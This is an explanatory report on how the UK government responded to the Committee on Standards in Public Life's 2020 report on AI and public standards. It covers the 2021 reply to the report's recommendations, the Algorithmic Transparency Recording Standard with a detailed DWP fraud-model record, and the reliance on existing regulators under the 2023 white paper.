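# What followed Lord Evans's 2020 report on AI and public standards

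## The 2020 report and the government's reply of May 2021

The Committee on Standards in Public Life was an independent body that advised the UK Prime Minister on ethical standards in public life. John Major set it up in October 1994, and the Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced it on 13 October 2025. The Committee could hold inquiries, make recommendations and later check whether anyone had acted on them, but it could not enforce them or investigate individual allegations of misconduct. Its first report set out seven standards for holders of public office: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. These are usually called the Nolan Principles, after Lord Nolan, the Committee's first chair. They apply across central and local government, the police, the courts, schools and the health service, and to private companies that deliver public services.

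In 2019 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, then chaired by Lord Evans of Weardale, a former head of MI5, began a review of artificial intelligence in the public sector. It published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, on 10 February 2020. For the review, the Committee and its staff held 50 meetings with officials, academics, companies and campaigners, ran three roundtables and took written evidence, but did not hold a formal public consultation. They also commissioned two focus groups and a poll of 2,016 adults.

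### Findings

The Committee concluded that the Nolan Principles did not need to be rewritten for AI. Its contributors thought them sound, and public bodies already knew them. The difficulty was in upholding the principles of openness, accountability and objectivity.

The Committee's harshest verdict was that government "is failing on openness". Staff at the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for AI, and at the government's own data ethics unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), told the Committee that even they could not find out which departments used AI, or how. Most of what the public knew came from journalists and academics, who worked from freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions and badly formatted procurement data.

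The Committee thought it was too early to judge AI's effect on accountability. AI might make it unclear who in an organisation was responsible for a decision, and might leave an official unable to explain it to the person affected. But the Committee considered fears of "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, somewhat overstated, because most public-sector data was simple enough for simple models, which officials could interpret with little loss of accuracy. Suppliers said that they could often make their products more explainable but that public buyers rarely asked them to. The Committee had also heard that public bodies were unlikely to use very complex systems, such as neural networks, in the near future, and this part of its reasoning has dated. Four years later, the Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards: An Update on Progress Made Against Our 2020 Recommendations*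 acknowledged that public bodies might already be using foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

The Committee saw biased data as a threat to objectivity, because a system that learns from past decisions repeats any prejudice in them. It gave the example of a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications, which would discriminate against applicants from certain countries if officials had done so in the past. Deleting race from the data helps only a little, because a postcode can stand in for it. Some witnesses also saw an advantage, because the same statistical methods can expose discrimination that nobody had been able to measure.

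Most of the public-sector AI the Committee saw was still in development or at the proof-of-concept stage, with health and policing furthest ahead. Doctors were confident they could fit AI into medicine's existing system of trials and professional standards. Police forces had no comparable process for evaluating or buying facial recognition or crime-prediction software, and the Committee judged policing far more typical of the public sector than medicine.

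In the poll, 53% of respondents were not confident that government would use AI ethically, while 31% were. Some 69% said they would be more comfortable if a human operator had the final say, 66% if there were a right of appeal to a human specialist, and only 36% if a government ethics regulator gave its approval.

### The fifteen recommendations

The Committee addressed recommendations 1 to 8 to government, national bodies and regulators. They cover ethical principles, legal compliance, equality law, regulation, purchasing, impact assessment and disclosure.

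Recommendations 9 to 15 were for providers of public services, such as councils, police forces and contractors. The Committee wanted them to assess a system's effect on public standards when designing it and again after any substantial change (9), and to take account of the full diversity of the population (10). They should document who is responsible for what (11), monitor the system in use (12) and set up proper scrutiny of it (13). They must always tell citizens how to appeal against a decision that AI made or assisted (14), and they should keep training their staff (15).

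It is harder to tell how much compulsion the Committee had in mind. In his foreword, Lord Evans wrote of an urgent need for "practical guidance and enforceable regulation". Yet in a blog post published the same day, *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), the Committee wrote, "We do not call for a change in the law." The two positions are compatible, since ministers can bind their own departments without a statute, but the Committee did not specify what would bind everyone else. Even recommendation 7, on mandatory impact assessments, opens by asking government to "consider how" such a requirement might fit into existing processes, which left room for a minister to do less.

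### Reception in 2020

Two days after publication, the House of Lords debated public-sector algorithms. Lord Stunell (2020), a member of the Committee, commended the report in *Algorithms*. The minister replied that the government had "noted the recommendations", including those on transparency and equality law, according to the debate transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Algorithms* (2020). In the trade press, Computing's headline was about transparency (*Public sector lacks transparency in the use of AI, warns official report*), while Legal Futures' was about the proposed adviser to regulators (*Standards committee backs AI "regulatory assurance body"*). Ben Taylor, chief technology officer of the AI company Rainbird and a contributor to the review, was more worried than the Committee about black boxes. He argued in Silicon UK's *AI and Public Standards* that only a return to rules-based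 AI, which non-specialists can audit, would make these systems safe in public services.

In March, the Committee's *AI in the UK* (2020) welcomed early progress on guidance and said that its recommendation on equality law, "one of the Committee's most important", had been well received. In August, an algorithm for awarding A-level grades, which replaced exams cancelled because of the pandemic, caused a national outcry. The Committee's *Decision making by algorithm must meet Nolan's tests* (2020) called the affair a high-stakes example of the problems anticipated in its February report, to which the government had still not replied.

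### The reply of 19 May 2021

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport replied fifteen months after the report, in its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021). In a covering letter, Matt Warman, the Minister for Digital Infrastructure, thanked Lord Evans for his "forbearance" during an extraordinary year and pointed to the demands of Covid-19. He hoped the Committee would be pleased that several government initiatives were "closely aligned" with its recommendations, but conceded that there was "still significant work to be done" in other areas. He added that the pandemic had forced the government into quick solutions, some of them in areas related to AI, and that difficulties there might affect the public's view of AI. Warman gave no example, but the A-level algorithm fits the description well.

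Covid-19 can explain only some of the delay, because slow replies to the Committee were common. When the Committee published the AI report in February 2020, it was still waiting for a formal response to its 2018 report on private providers of public services. Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog calls on Government to respond to recommendations* reported that the Committee's 2019 report on ethics in local government had gone unanswered for about two and a half years.

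| No. | What the Committee asked for | What the government answered | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative set of ethical principles; clearer guidance | A web page listing existing resources | Pointer to existing work |
| 2 | A public statement of legal compliance before a system goes live | A pilot of algorithmic transparency | Different measure |
| 3 | Guidance on the Equality Act 2010 | Guidance on the public sector equality duty | Commitment, on narrower terms |
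| 4 | A regulatory assurance body: the CDEI, on a statutory footing | A consultation on the CDEI; forums of existing regulators | Different measure |
| 5 | Ethical standards in tenders and contracts | Procurement guidelines of June 2020 | Pointer to existing work |
| 6 | Tools to help buyers find ethical AI products | A purchasing system with a baseline standard for suppliers | Pointer to existing work |
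| 7 | Mandatory, published AI impact assessments | Self-scored questions in the Data Ethics Framework | Different measure |
| 8 | Guidelines on disclosing AI systems | A pilot of algorithmic transparency | Commitment to a pilot |
| 9–15 | Good governance by providers of public services | Nothing | No answer |

**Principles and guidance (1).** Public bodies had three sets of ethical principles to choose from: one from the Alan Turing Institute, known as FAST SUM, one from the OECD, and the government's own Data Ethics Framework. The department agreed that the variety "may lead to confusion". It explained that the sets had different histories and purposes, and it referred readers to a new online list of resources. The Committee had asked it to state the standing of each set. It described the Data Ethics Framework as one of the default ways of working, but did not say how the three sets ranked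 against each other. The Committee had also wanted the government to make its guide to using AI easier to follow. An improved edition had appeared in January 2020, a month before the report, so the published recommendation cannot have prompted it.

**Legal compliance (recommendation 2).** Lawyers had told the Committee that public bodies, especially the police, were introducing intrusive technology on a legal basis pieced together from several sources. The Committee therefore wanted each body to set out in advance how its use of AI complied with the law. The department answered that it would "explore" a mechanism for transparency about algorithms and pilot it with the CDEI that year. This did not address the recommendation, because a body can describe what a system does without identifying the law that permits it, even if the body has no legal power to use the system. The department gave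 much the same answer to recommendation 8, offering the same pilot and repeating one sentence word for word.

**Equality law (3).** The government came closer to fully accepting this recommendation than any other. It said the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, would write guidance for public authorities "in light of the request" from the Committee. The department did not credit the Committee so directly with prompting work anywhere else in the reply. However, the promised guidance covered only the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. The Committee had asked for guidance on the whole Act, including its bans on direct and indirect discrimination. Work had stopped after initial meetings in February 2020 and would resume "in the next financial year". The reply was dated seven weeks into a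 new financial year, so it is unclear which year this meant.

**The regulatory assurance body (4).** The Committee wanted an independent adviser that would find gaps in regulation and help existing regulators with AI. It endorsed the CDEI for the role, largely in line with the government's own plans, which already included putting the CDEI on a statutory footing. By May 2021 that plan was in doubt. The department reported that it had consulted in late 2020 on whether statutory status would help the CDEI at all, and that advice would go to ministers "in April 2021". April had already passed when the reply was published, so apparently nobody had updated the text.

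The functions it had consulted on were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing interventions. The department pointed to a different body for finding gaps in regulation, a new forum of the competition, data protection and communications regulators. That forum dealt with digital markets, which are not closely related to a council's or a police force's use of AI. A larger working group of 32 regulators and other organisations was a better fit, because a subgroup would identify gaps, consider training needs and discuss how to take the recommendations forward.

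**Purchasing (5 and 6).** The department answered these two recommendations together and had more work to cite. Its procurement guidelines of June 2020 advised buyers to use diverse teams and to assess a system's effect on equality as well as on data protection. But that work dated back to a 2018 agreement with the World Economic Forum, and the Committee had already read and praised a draft from September 2019. The Committee still made recommendation 5 because the guidelines were only advisory and it wanted ethical terms written into tenders and contracts.

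The government answered recommendation 6 with a purchasing system for AI. The department dated the system to September 2020, but the Crown Commercial Service, the government's purchasing agency, later dated it to December. Suppliers had to meet a baseline ethical standard to join. This keeps out the worst suppliers but does little to help buyers compare the rest, whereas the Committee had suggested classifying products by features such as explainability.

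**Impact assessment (7).** The reply differs most from the Committee's request on this recommendation. The Committee had asked for mandatory, public assessments. The department pointed to the updated Data Ethics Framework, in which project teams answer a set of questions and a "simple scoring system" flags where they need to do more. It did not address whether assessments should be mandatory or public. It added that a National AI Strategy would follow later in the year.

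The best argument for the Committee's proposal appears a few pages earlier in the same document. Under recommendation 2, the department quoted an international statement on AI and human rights that the UK had signed. Its signatories agreed that states should protect human rights through processes such as impact assessments, made transparent wherever possible, and that assessment should begin before deployment and continue throughout a system's life. The department did not mention this commitment in its reply to recommendation 7.

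**Disclosure (8).** The government had promised in its National Data Strategy of September 2020 to "scope and pilot methods to enhance algorithmic transparency", and the department now confirmed that work with the CDEI was under way. The pilot led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the template on which public bodies now describe their algorithmic tools. The promise came seven months after the report, so some influence is plausible, but the Committee had said in its launch-day post that it was adding its voice to those of the Law Society and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

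**Providers of public services (9 to 15).** The reply ends at recommendation 8. The heading for the second group was run into the text of that recommendation by mistake, with nothing beneath it. One defence of the omission is that the Committee had addressed these seven recommendations to providers. Evans (2023), in *Lord Evans to Minister for AI*, also thanked the government for its views on "some of our recommendations" and asked for an update only on the first eight. But government departments are themselves providers of public services, including the Home Office, whose visa tool the Committee had cited. A minister could have told departments to follow recommendations 9 to 15 without waiting for anyone else.

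### Reaction to the reply

Lord Clement-Jones (2021) went through the government's answers in the House of Lords on 9 September 2021, in *Standards in Public Life Debate*. He was well informed but not quite detached, as he had chaired the Lords committee on AI and the Evans review had consulted him. He saw "some progress", and listed the resource page, the procurement guide and the promised equality guidance. But he said the position on the AI systems that government deployed was "still extremely unsatisfactory".

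He complained that the government was good at adopting principles but had set up little to make anyone follow them. He thought it still lacked risk-based impact assessment before deployment, regular audit and inspection, independent oversight, a public register of algorithms, and redress for people harmed by biased or mistaken decisions. Much of this matches what the department had sidestepped in its reply to recommendation 7 or omitted along with recommendations 13 and 14. His call for a register went further than the Committee, which had advised against building transparency around a central database.

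## Publishing records of government algorithms

In its 2020 report, the Committee on Standards in Public Life said that the Law Society's proposed register of algorithms in criminal justice could extend to other public services, with a sensible threshold for inclusion. But it concluded that even a central register of only the most significant systems might become an overwhelming bureaucratic task. Contributors had complained that existing registers of public contracts were badly formatted, incomplete and hard to search. The Committee also thought that people who wanted to know how a public body used AI would look on that body's own website, not a central government one.

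The Committee preferred guidelines on what each body should disclose and where. People working on public-sector AI projects had told it that sensational press coverage made public bodies wary of openness, and policy experts had said that the best incentive for openness was often the personal commitment of the staff involved. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 already required public bodies to publish information without waiting for a request, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, told the Committee that it was difficult to assess how far they complied.

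The Committee asked for more on impact assessments than on disclosure. It had heard that officials too often completed them as a formality after a project had been approved. It therefore wanted every machine learning system assessed before deployment and again as it developed, with the results published. It wanted the CDEI to set the questions, because letting departments write their own would allow them to "mark their own homework", as one expert put it. Many contributors admired Canada's version, a compulsory electronic questionnaire that generates a risk score. British public bodies already carried out data protection and equality assessments, but contributors did not think these covered every risk to public standards.

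### How the ATRS works

The government built a central repository after all. The ATRS includes both the template and a searchable GOV.UK collection of completed records, one for each algorithmic tool.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which organisations must take part. It applies to government departments, and to arm's-length bodies (agencies and similar organisations that ministers do not run directly) that provide front-line services or routinely deal with the public. These organisations must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. The duty starts at the pilot stage.

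Whether an organisation must publish a record of a tool depends more on how it uses the tool than on how advanced the tool is. Software that converts handwriting to text needs no record when archivists use it on old documents, but needs one when a department uses it to read application forms, because it may misread some people's handwriting and harm their applications. A civil servant can use Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting without creating a record, but a department that uses a language model to summarise the public's replies to a consultation must publish one. Models that forecast demand for a service are usually exempt because they do not affect decisions about particular people.

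Each department names one official to find its algorithmic tools and coordinate the paperwork. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) has two tiers. Tier 1 is a single sheet for the general public, with the tool's name, a short description and contact details. Tier 2 is for journalists, researchers, campaigners and other public bodies. Its eight sheets cover who is responsible for the tool, why they use it, how it fits into a decision, how people can appeal, how the model works, what data it uses, and what risks it carries. Most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information, according to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023).

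The team then sends the form to the officials who run the ATRS, now part of the Government Digital Service (GDS) within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They check that the language is clear and no field is missing, then publish the record. The guidance describes their review as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". More recent guidance, quoted in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), also requires written approval before publication from the team using the tool, the senior official responsible for it and the press office. In some high-profile cases a minister may have to agree as well.

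Exemptions from publication follow freedom of information law. Officials consider how they would respond if somebody requested a complete version of the record. They publish what they would release, and remove or make less specific any details they would black out. They withhold the whole record only in the rare case where they could not even confirm that the tool exists. The government warns departments against overusing the exemption for commercial secrets, arguing that companies selling algorithms to the state should accept this level of openness.

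### One record in detail

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. These are payments for people who have claimed the benefit and cannot wait for their first regular payment. DWP paid 1.4 million of them in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP published an ATRS record of the model on 16 December 2025.

A claimant can learn a good deal about the process from the record. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP also sends the employee a random selection of other requests and does not reveal which ones the model flagged, so that a high score cannot prejudice the decision. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. When an employee approved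 a flagged request, the claimant typically waited one day longer than people whose requests were approved automatically. DWP does not say how many honest claimants the model flags for each dishonest one.

DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. They include how often it uses the model, how the model is built, and nearly everything about the data used to develop it. DWP also withheld the "model name" field, although the record is titled "Universal Credit Advances Model". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a fraudster who knew which details raised the score could change them. But government policy advises departments to give a broad description where they cannot be specific, and DWP mostly gave only the section number. A rough indication of the quantity of data seems unlikely to help anyone cheat.

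The record is a partial success for recommendation 8, on disclosure. In 2020 even government specialists could not find out who was using AI. Anyone can now find this model, read what it is for and see which parts of its design DWP has kept secret.

The record does much less to meet recommendation 2, under which public bodies would publish a statement of legal compliance before using a system. It has no field for the law that permits the tool, and DWP did not volunteer the information elsewhere. DWP came closest by saying that a human makes every payment decision. That is legally relevant because data protection law has special rules for decisions made solely by a computer, but it does not explain how the model complies with equality law or the rest of data protection law. The record also appeared well after deployment, as DWP was already using the model in the 2024/25 financial year.

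On recommendation 7, the ATRS has a field for impact assessments, but teams need only list those they have conducted, and the guidance does not require them to conduct any. In its worked example, a fictional council lists a data protection assessment and an equality assessment, the same two that the Committee's contributors had found insufficient. DWP's entry links to a fairness assessment of its model. The assessment is public, as the Committee wanted, but DWP conducted it itself, using results from a year when the model was already handling real claims.

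DWP's summary of that assessment is also selective. In the record, DWP repeats the conclusion that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that continued use is reasonable. It omits the qualification in the next sentence of its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which says that DWP will retrain the model because a better match to fraud risks could reduce inconsistencies in the statistical disparities it had measured. Readers have to follow the record's link to the assessment to find this. The field for risks and mitigations repeats the reassurance and names no risks.

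### From voluntary standard to requirement

The CDEI and the Central Digital and Data Office, a Cabinet Office unit, published the first version of the standard in November 2021. The CDEI's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) describes how they tested it with volunteer teams from January 2022. Each team attended an introductory session and a workshop, drafted its record with help, and discussed the experience with the organisers. The first reports appeared that June. One covered QCovid, a model the health service had used to decide which patients to add to its list of people at high risk from Covid-19.

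Few public bodies published records voluntarily. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records as of May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years.

The ATRS became compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024, the day the government announced the requirement. The government's policy gives that date, but *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives 2025. The government did not publish the detailed scope, including which arm's-length bodies had to comply, until December 2024, so the requirement had little practical effect on much of central government before 2025.

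| Date | What happened | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First version of the standard, for voluntary use | The whole public sector |
| 6 February 2024 | Government announces the requirement | Government departments |
| March 2024 | Phased introduction begins | Departments, starting with 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs |
| 17 December 2024 | Government publishes the scope and exemptions | Departments and public-facing arm's-length bodies |
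| February 2025 | ATRS becomes part of spending controls | Central government |
| July 2025 | GDS begins a campaign of support sessions | Public bodies |
| December 2025 | Records complete for tools identified by March 2025 | Departments only |

The last entry comes from the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, which overstates the result by calling it "a full picture" of central government services. The total excludes arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department found or adopted after March 2025, and it relies on departments to identify their own tools. Still, the repository had grown to 125 records by April 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier.

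The government has no strong means of enforcing the requirement. Since February 2025, departments seeking approval for digital spending have had to publish records or show how they plan to, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported. They need to explain their answer only if reviewers have put the project in a higher-risk category. Even then, answering "no" "will not lead to an automatic rejection", according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

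The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* confirms that the ATRS is still only a recommendation outside central government. The UK government repository lists nine of the country's several hundred councils as contributors. The gap matters most in policing, where the Committee had found intrusive technology and no settled process for evaluating it. DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request said that police forces did not have to take part because they are operationally independent of government. The department had received two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from the West Midlands.

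Only some of the Committee's objections to a register have held up. The paperwork has not been overwhelming, because the government has left out most of the public sector. The repository is reasonably easy to search, and visitors can filter it by organisation, purpose and type of technology. The Committee's concerns about incomplete records and about where people look for information were better founded. GDS encourages organisations to link to records from their own websites but does not require it. In the Universal Credit record, DWP entered "N/A" for the tool's web page, so someone applying for an advance would have to know that the repository existed to find the record.

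### Missing records

In 2024 the Guardian asked Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, about the lack of transparency. He accepted that "the public have a right to know" when government used algorithms on their behalf, and his department promised to publish more records soon, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*. A batch followed in December, along with the policy on scope. In UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, welcomed the new records but said there was "still a long way to go" on public trust. She cited the government's own research, which had found that only four in ten people trusted it to be transparent about its use of data.

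DWP became the main test of the new requirement. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had already criticised it for keeping the results of an earlier fairness analysis of the advances model secret. DWP's reason was that publication might help fraudsters, according to the charity's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. By 29 January 2025, almost a year after the requirement was announced, DWP had published no ATRS records. That day a member of the public asked it for a list of the tools it planned to record, its timetable, and any assessment of why it had not complied.

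DWP replied that it held no timetable and no such assessment. It had a list but refused to release it because it intended to publish the information at some point. In the meantime it had published its first record, on a tool for matching medical information in claims for Employment and Support Allowance. In March an MP asked when the record for the advances model would appear. The minister answered that DWP was working with DSIT to finalise it, but gave no date (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025).

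The requester complained to the ICO. DWP argued that early release could mislead people because it had not finished checking the records. It blamed delays on changes in government, which the Commissioner took to mean the 2024 general election. The Commissioner was not persuaded, because the request was for a list of names rather than the records themselves, and some of the tools were already in use. He also considered it unfair to the people concerned to withhold the list indefinitely. On 24 September 2025 he gave DWP 30 days to release it. Failure to comply could lead to contempt proceedings, but failure to publish an ATRS record cannot, because the duty to publish one is government policy, not law.

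Publishing the ATRS record did not settle the argument about the model. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wrote in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model had profiled around a million people in a year and was "riddled with algorithmic bias". DWP judged that its own statistics raised minimal concerns. Outsiders cannot use the record to decide between these views, because most of the information that would help is in the withheld fields.

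Some in Parliament had wanted a stronger duty earlier, and after the white paper of March 2023 a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its view on the case for statutory transparency obligations. Ministers replied that the ATRS was "a maturing standard", still evolving with the government's understanding of the risks, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. That was a fair reason to wait in 2023, when public bodies had published only a handful of records. It is weaker now that the standard has reached its fourth version and departments have been required to use it for more than two years.

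In March 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. In its short account, GDS describes the method as an analysis of published records and mentions "insights" for future work, but reports no findings. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear and complete, but officials would need evidence from readers to know whether anyone trusted the government more as a result.

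### The Committee's share of the credit

DSIT's 2024 statement that the ATRS directly addressed recommendation 8 is accurate, but it does not mean that the recommendation caused the ATRS. The best evidence of influence dates from the launch in 2021, when the chair of the AI Council, the government's panel of outside advisers, said the Committee was among those whose advice she had urged ministers to consider.

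The CDEI's review of bias in algorithmic decision-making also called for more openness from public bodies. The Office for Statistics Regulation wanted a directory of guidance for those using algorithms, and the government had made its own commitments in the National Data Strategy of 2020 and the National AI Strategy of 2021. *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a guest post on the regulator's blog, presents the ATRS as a response to these calls and commitments. The government also promised algorithmic transparency in its 2021–2023 action plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and campaigners. The exam-grading affair of August 2020 had also shown ministers how much an unexplained algorithm could damage them politically.

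The CDEI's role is the strongest reason not to give the Committee a large share of the credit. While the Committee was gathering evidence, the CDEI told it that a national register of automated decision-making tools in criminal justice would appear to support the Nolan Principles, and might suit other parts of the public sector. The CDEI also said it would be interested in running one. The Committee advised against a centralised database, but the CDEI later helped create one. The Committee probably strengthened the case for disclosure, but the CDEI had more influence on the form it took.

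## Relying on existing regulators

In recommendation 4, the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked ministers to rely on existing regulators instead of creating one for AI. It wanted the CDEI, which also helped to create the ATRS, to be the regulators' independent adviser. By 2024 the government had decided to use existing regulators, but it had given the adviser's job to its own officials.

### The argument over a single regulator

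Most contributors told the Committee on Standards in Public Life that a single AI regulator would be impractical. The risks of an automated decision depend on the service that uses it, and a new body would "inevitably overlap" with regulators that had to deal with AI in their own fields anyway. Helen Margetts, who directed the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme, warned against asking for a "new, shiny" regulator when the existing ones had a lot of expertise.

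Others wanted stronger regulation. In written evidence, Emma Carmel described a statutory body similar to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics. The new body could license AI technology and lead on standards and assessment. The Committee also considered the views of Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge who had called for an expert commission on algorithms in a November 2019 lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, published by the UK Supreme Court (2019).

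Sales worried that a department that buys an algorithm from a contractor might be unable to judge it, and that the MPs who scrutinise the department were unlikely to do better. He also thought individual rights were of limited use to people who know too little about a system to challenge it. He proposed a commission of programmers, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, to examine important systems before and after they were introduced. It would see commercially sensitive code in confidence and publish as much of its findings as possible. Judges could ask it for a neutral evaluation instead of hearing rival experts.

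Sales also suggested more ambitious versions, in which the commission would act like a utility regulator, or almost like a constitutional court for code. He admitted that the scheme would be expensive, that it would be hard to find all the important privately held algorithms, and that one expert elite would be monitoring another.

The Committee agreed that regulators lacked expertise, but its remedy was much milder, an adviser that would help regulators and would not inspect systems itself. The objection about overlap is convincing against a new regulator with powers in every sector. It is weaker against the simplest version of Sales's commission, a pool of technical experts for courts and Parliament to consult, because no existing regulator did that job.

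Relying on sector regulators also assumes that every sector has a suitable one. A council that uses AI to sort benefit claims has no equivalent of the medicines regulator. The ICO can examine how it handles personal data and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can examine discrimination, but neither is responsible for whether the system makes good decisions.

### How the 2023 white paper works

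In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government adopted the same approach for the whole economy. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), gave existing regulators five principles to apply. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. Organisations should be open about using them and able to explain how the systems reach decisions, to a degree that suits the risk. The systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights. It should be clear who is accountable for them, and people should be able to challenge a harmful decision where appropriate.

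Each regulator interprets the principles for its own field, and may decide that one of them requires no action. It then issues guidance, jointly with other regulators where their responsibilities overlap, and enforces the law with its existing powers. DSIT wanted regulators to concentrate on how organisations use AI, not on the technology itself. A chatbot that handles queries for a clothing shop needs less attention than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

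One of DSIT's examples is a fictional recruitment firm that uses AI to shortlist candidates. The EHRC, the ICO and the inspectorate for employment agencies could write joint guidance for such firms. It might cover what the firms should disclose, how they should look for bias and how candidates could contest a decision.

The principles have no legal force, and the framework created no new routes to redress. DSIT expected to place a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, but said it would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. It argued that early legislation would burden businesses and hold back innovation. Some regulators were concerned that without such a duty they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles.

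DSIT also promised central support. Officials would monitor how well the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, help businesses to navigate the rules and look for gaps between regulators' responsibilities. DSIT accepted that large language models have so many uses that no single regulator is likely to cover them, which weakens the case for regulating by sector. The Committee had accepted that case in 2020, when it expected public bodies to use mostly simple models.

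The framework closely resembles the first part of recommendation 4, but there is little evidence that the Committee was responsible. DSIT did not mention the Committee's report in the main text or annexes of the white paper. It said the principles built on those of the OECD, and it drew on a review of digital regulation by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. It had received more than 130 responses to a July 2022 policy paper, which had already proposed working through existing regulators.

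The idea also predated the Committee's review. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, concluded that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with the technology. The Committee's report may have made the policy easier to defend. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *input to the Committee on Standards in Public Life update on AI* (2024) says only that the government's approach "remains aligned" with the recommendation.

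### An adviser inside government

In 2020 the Committee had said that the adviser would need "full independence from government" to give objective advice without political interference, so it supported putting the CDEI on a statutory footing. That plan was already in doubt when the government replied in 2021. In July 2023 Evans wrote to Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, to ask what the CDEI would do in future, how the government planned to support regulators, and whether its "light-touch approach" had changed since the white paper consultation.

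The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replied in February 2024, a week after publishing its response to that consultation. It told the Committee that the regulatory assurance role "sits with the other central functions", meaning teams within government. The CDEI's main job was now to develop tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI, and the government had renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit to reflect this. The unit still gave regulators some help, such as working with the ICO and the EHRC on a competition to find new ways of tackling bias in AI systems.

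| What the Committee wanted from the adviser | What DSIT had provided or promised by February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Find gaps in regulation | A team to monitor AI risks; a review of gaps in regulators' powers |
| Advise individual regulators | Guidance on the five principles; £10 million for regulators' capabilities; a steering committee that included key regulators |
| Full independence from government | Teams inside government |
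| A statutory footing | None |

DSIT's choice had some advantages, because officials can see what is happening across government and can ask ministers to change a regulator's powers when they find a gap. But the Committee was concerned with the public sector's own use of AI, and DSIT's mission was to promote innovation and economic growth. Its staff would find it awkward to tell ministers that nobody was properly regulating another department's algorithms.

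DSIT had acknowledged in the white paper that an independent body might eventually do the job better, and promised to assess this after a year or more. It did not mention the promise in its reply to the Committee.

Independence alone would not have made the adviser effective. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In The Public Sector*, a legal commentary on the 2020 report, argued that it would also need a sufficiently broad remit and powers. The body the Committee proposed could advise a regulator but not make it act.

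The Committee on Standards in Public Life did not object when the government gave the assurance role to its own officials. In its 2024 update, the Committee described the government's approach as aligned with recommendation 4, including the part about access to advice from an assurance body. DSIT had quoted only the part about existing regulators when it claimed to be aligned. The Committee also left out DSIT's statement about where the assurance role now sat. It said that the update summarised what others had told it and did not assess policy, but on this point the summary was more favourable to the government than the government's own account.

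### What regulators told the Committee

The Committee surveyed regulators twice. In November 2020 it asked whether they knew where to find guidance on AI, how they were preparing for it, and how they made sure the bodies they oversaw were controlling the risks. Most were at a very early stage. Some lacked expertise or money, and others thought regulating AI was outside their remit.

The regulators' published replies varied widely. The Environment Agency answered the question about guidance with a single word, "No". The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, had already run a trial with healthcare providers and technology suppliers to identify what diagnostic services need in order to use machine learning well.

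In July 2023, the Committee wrote to 49 regulators for its second survey, and 25 replied. Evans (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards Report Follow Up*, asked the regulators what they had changed, what controls they could place on the use of AI, and whether they had enough advice.

Almost all of those 25 were reviewing or adapting their practices. Only the Food Standards Agency, the Office of Rail and Road and the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority had made no changes. The Office of Rail and Road blamed a lack of in-house skills and of contacts in government who could help. Some regulators said that tight budgets limited how quickly and widely they could respond to AI.

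Most regulators influenced the use of AI indirectly, through general standards of competence and conduct. Only a handful could control it through audit powers and sanctions. The replies published with the Advertising Standards Authority's *Regulators Progress Update* (2023) show the differences between regulators. The advertising regulator considered itself well equipped, and its own AI system was checking more than 200,000 adverts a month for breaches of its rules. The CQC had sometimes required a clinician to review medical images after an AI system had read them, but it said that care providers could sometimes start using AI without having to notify it.

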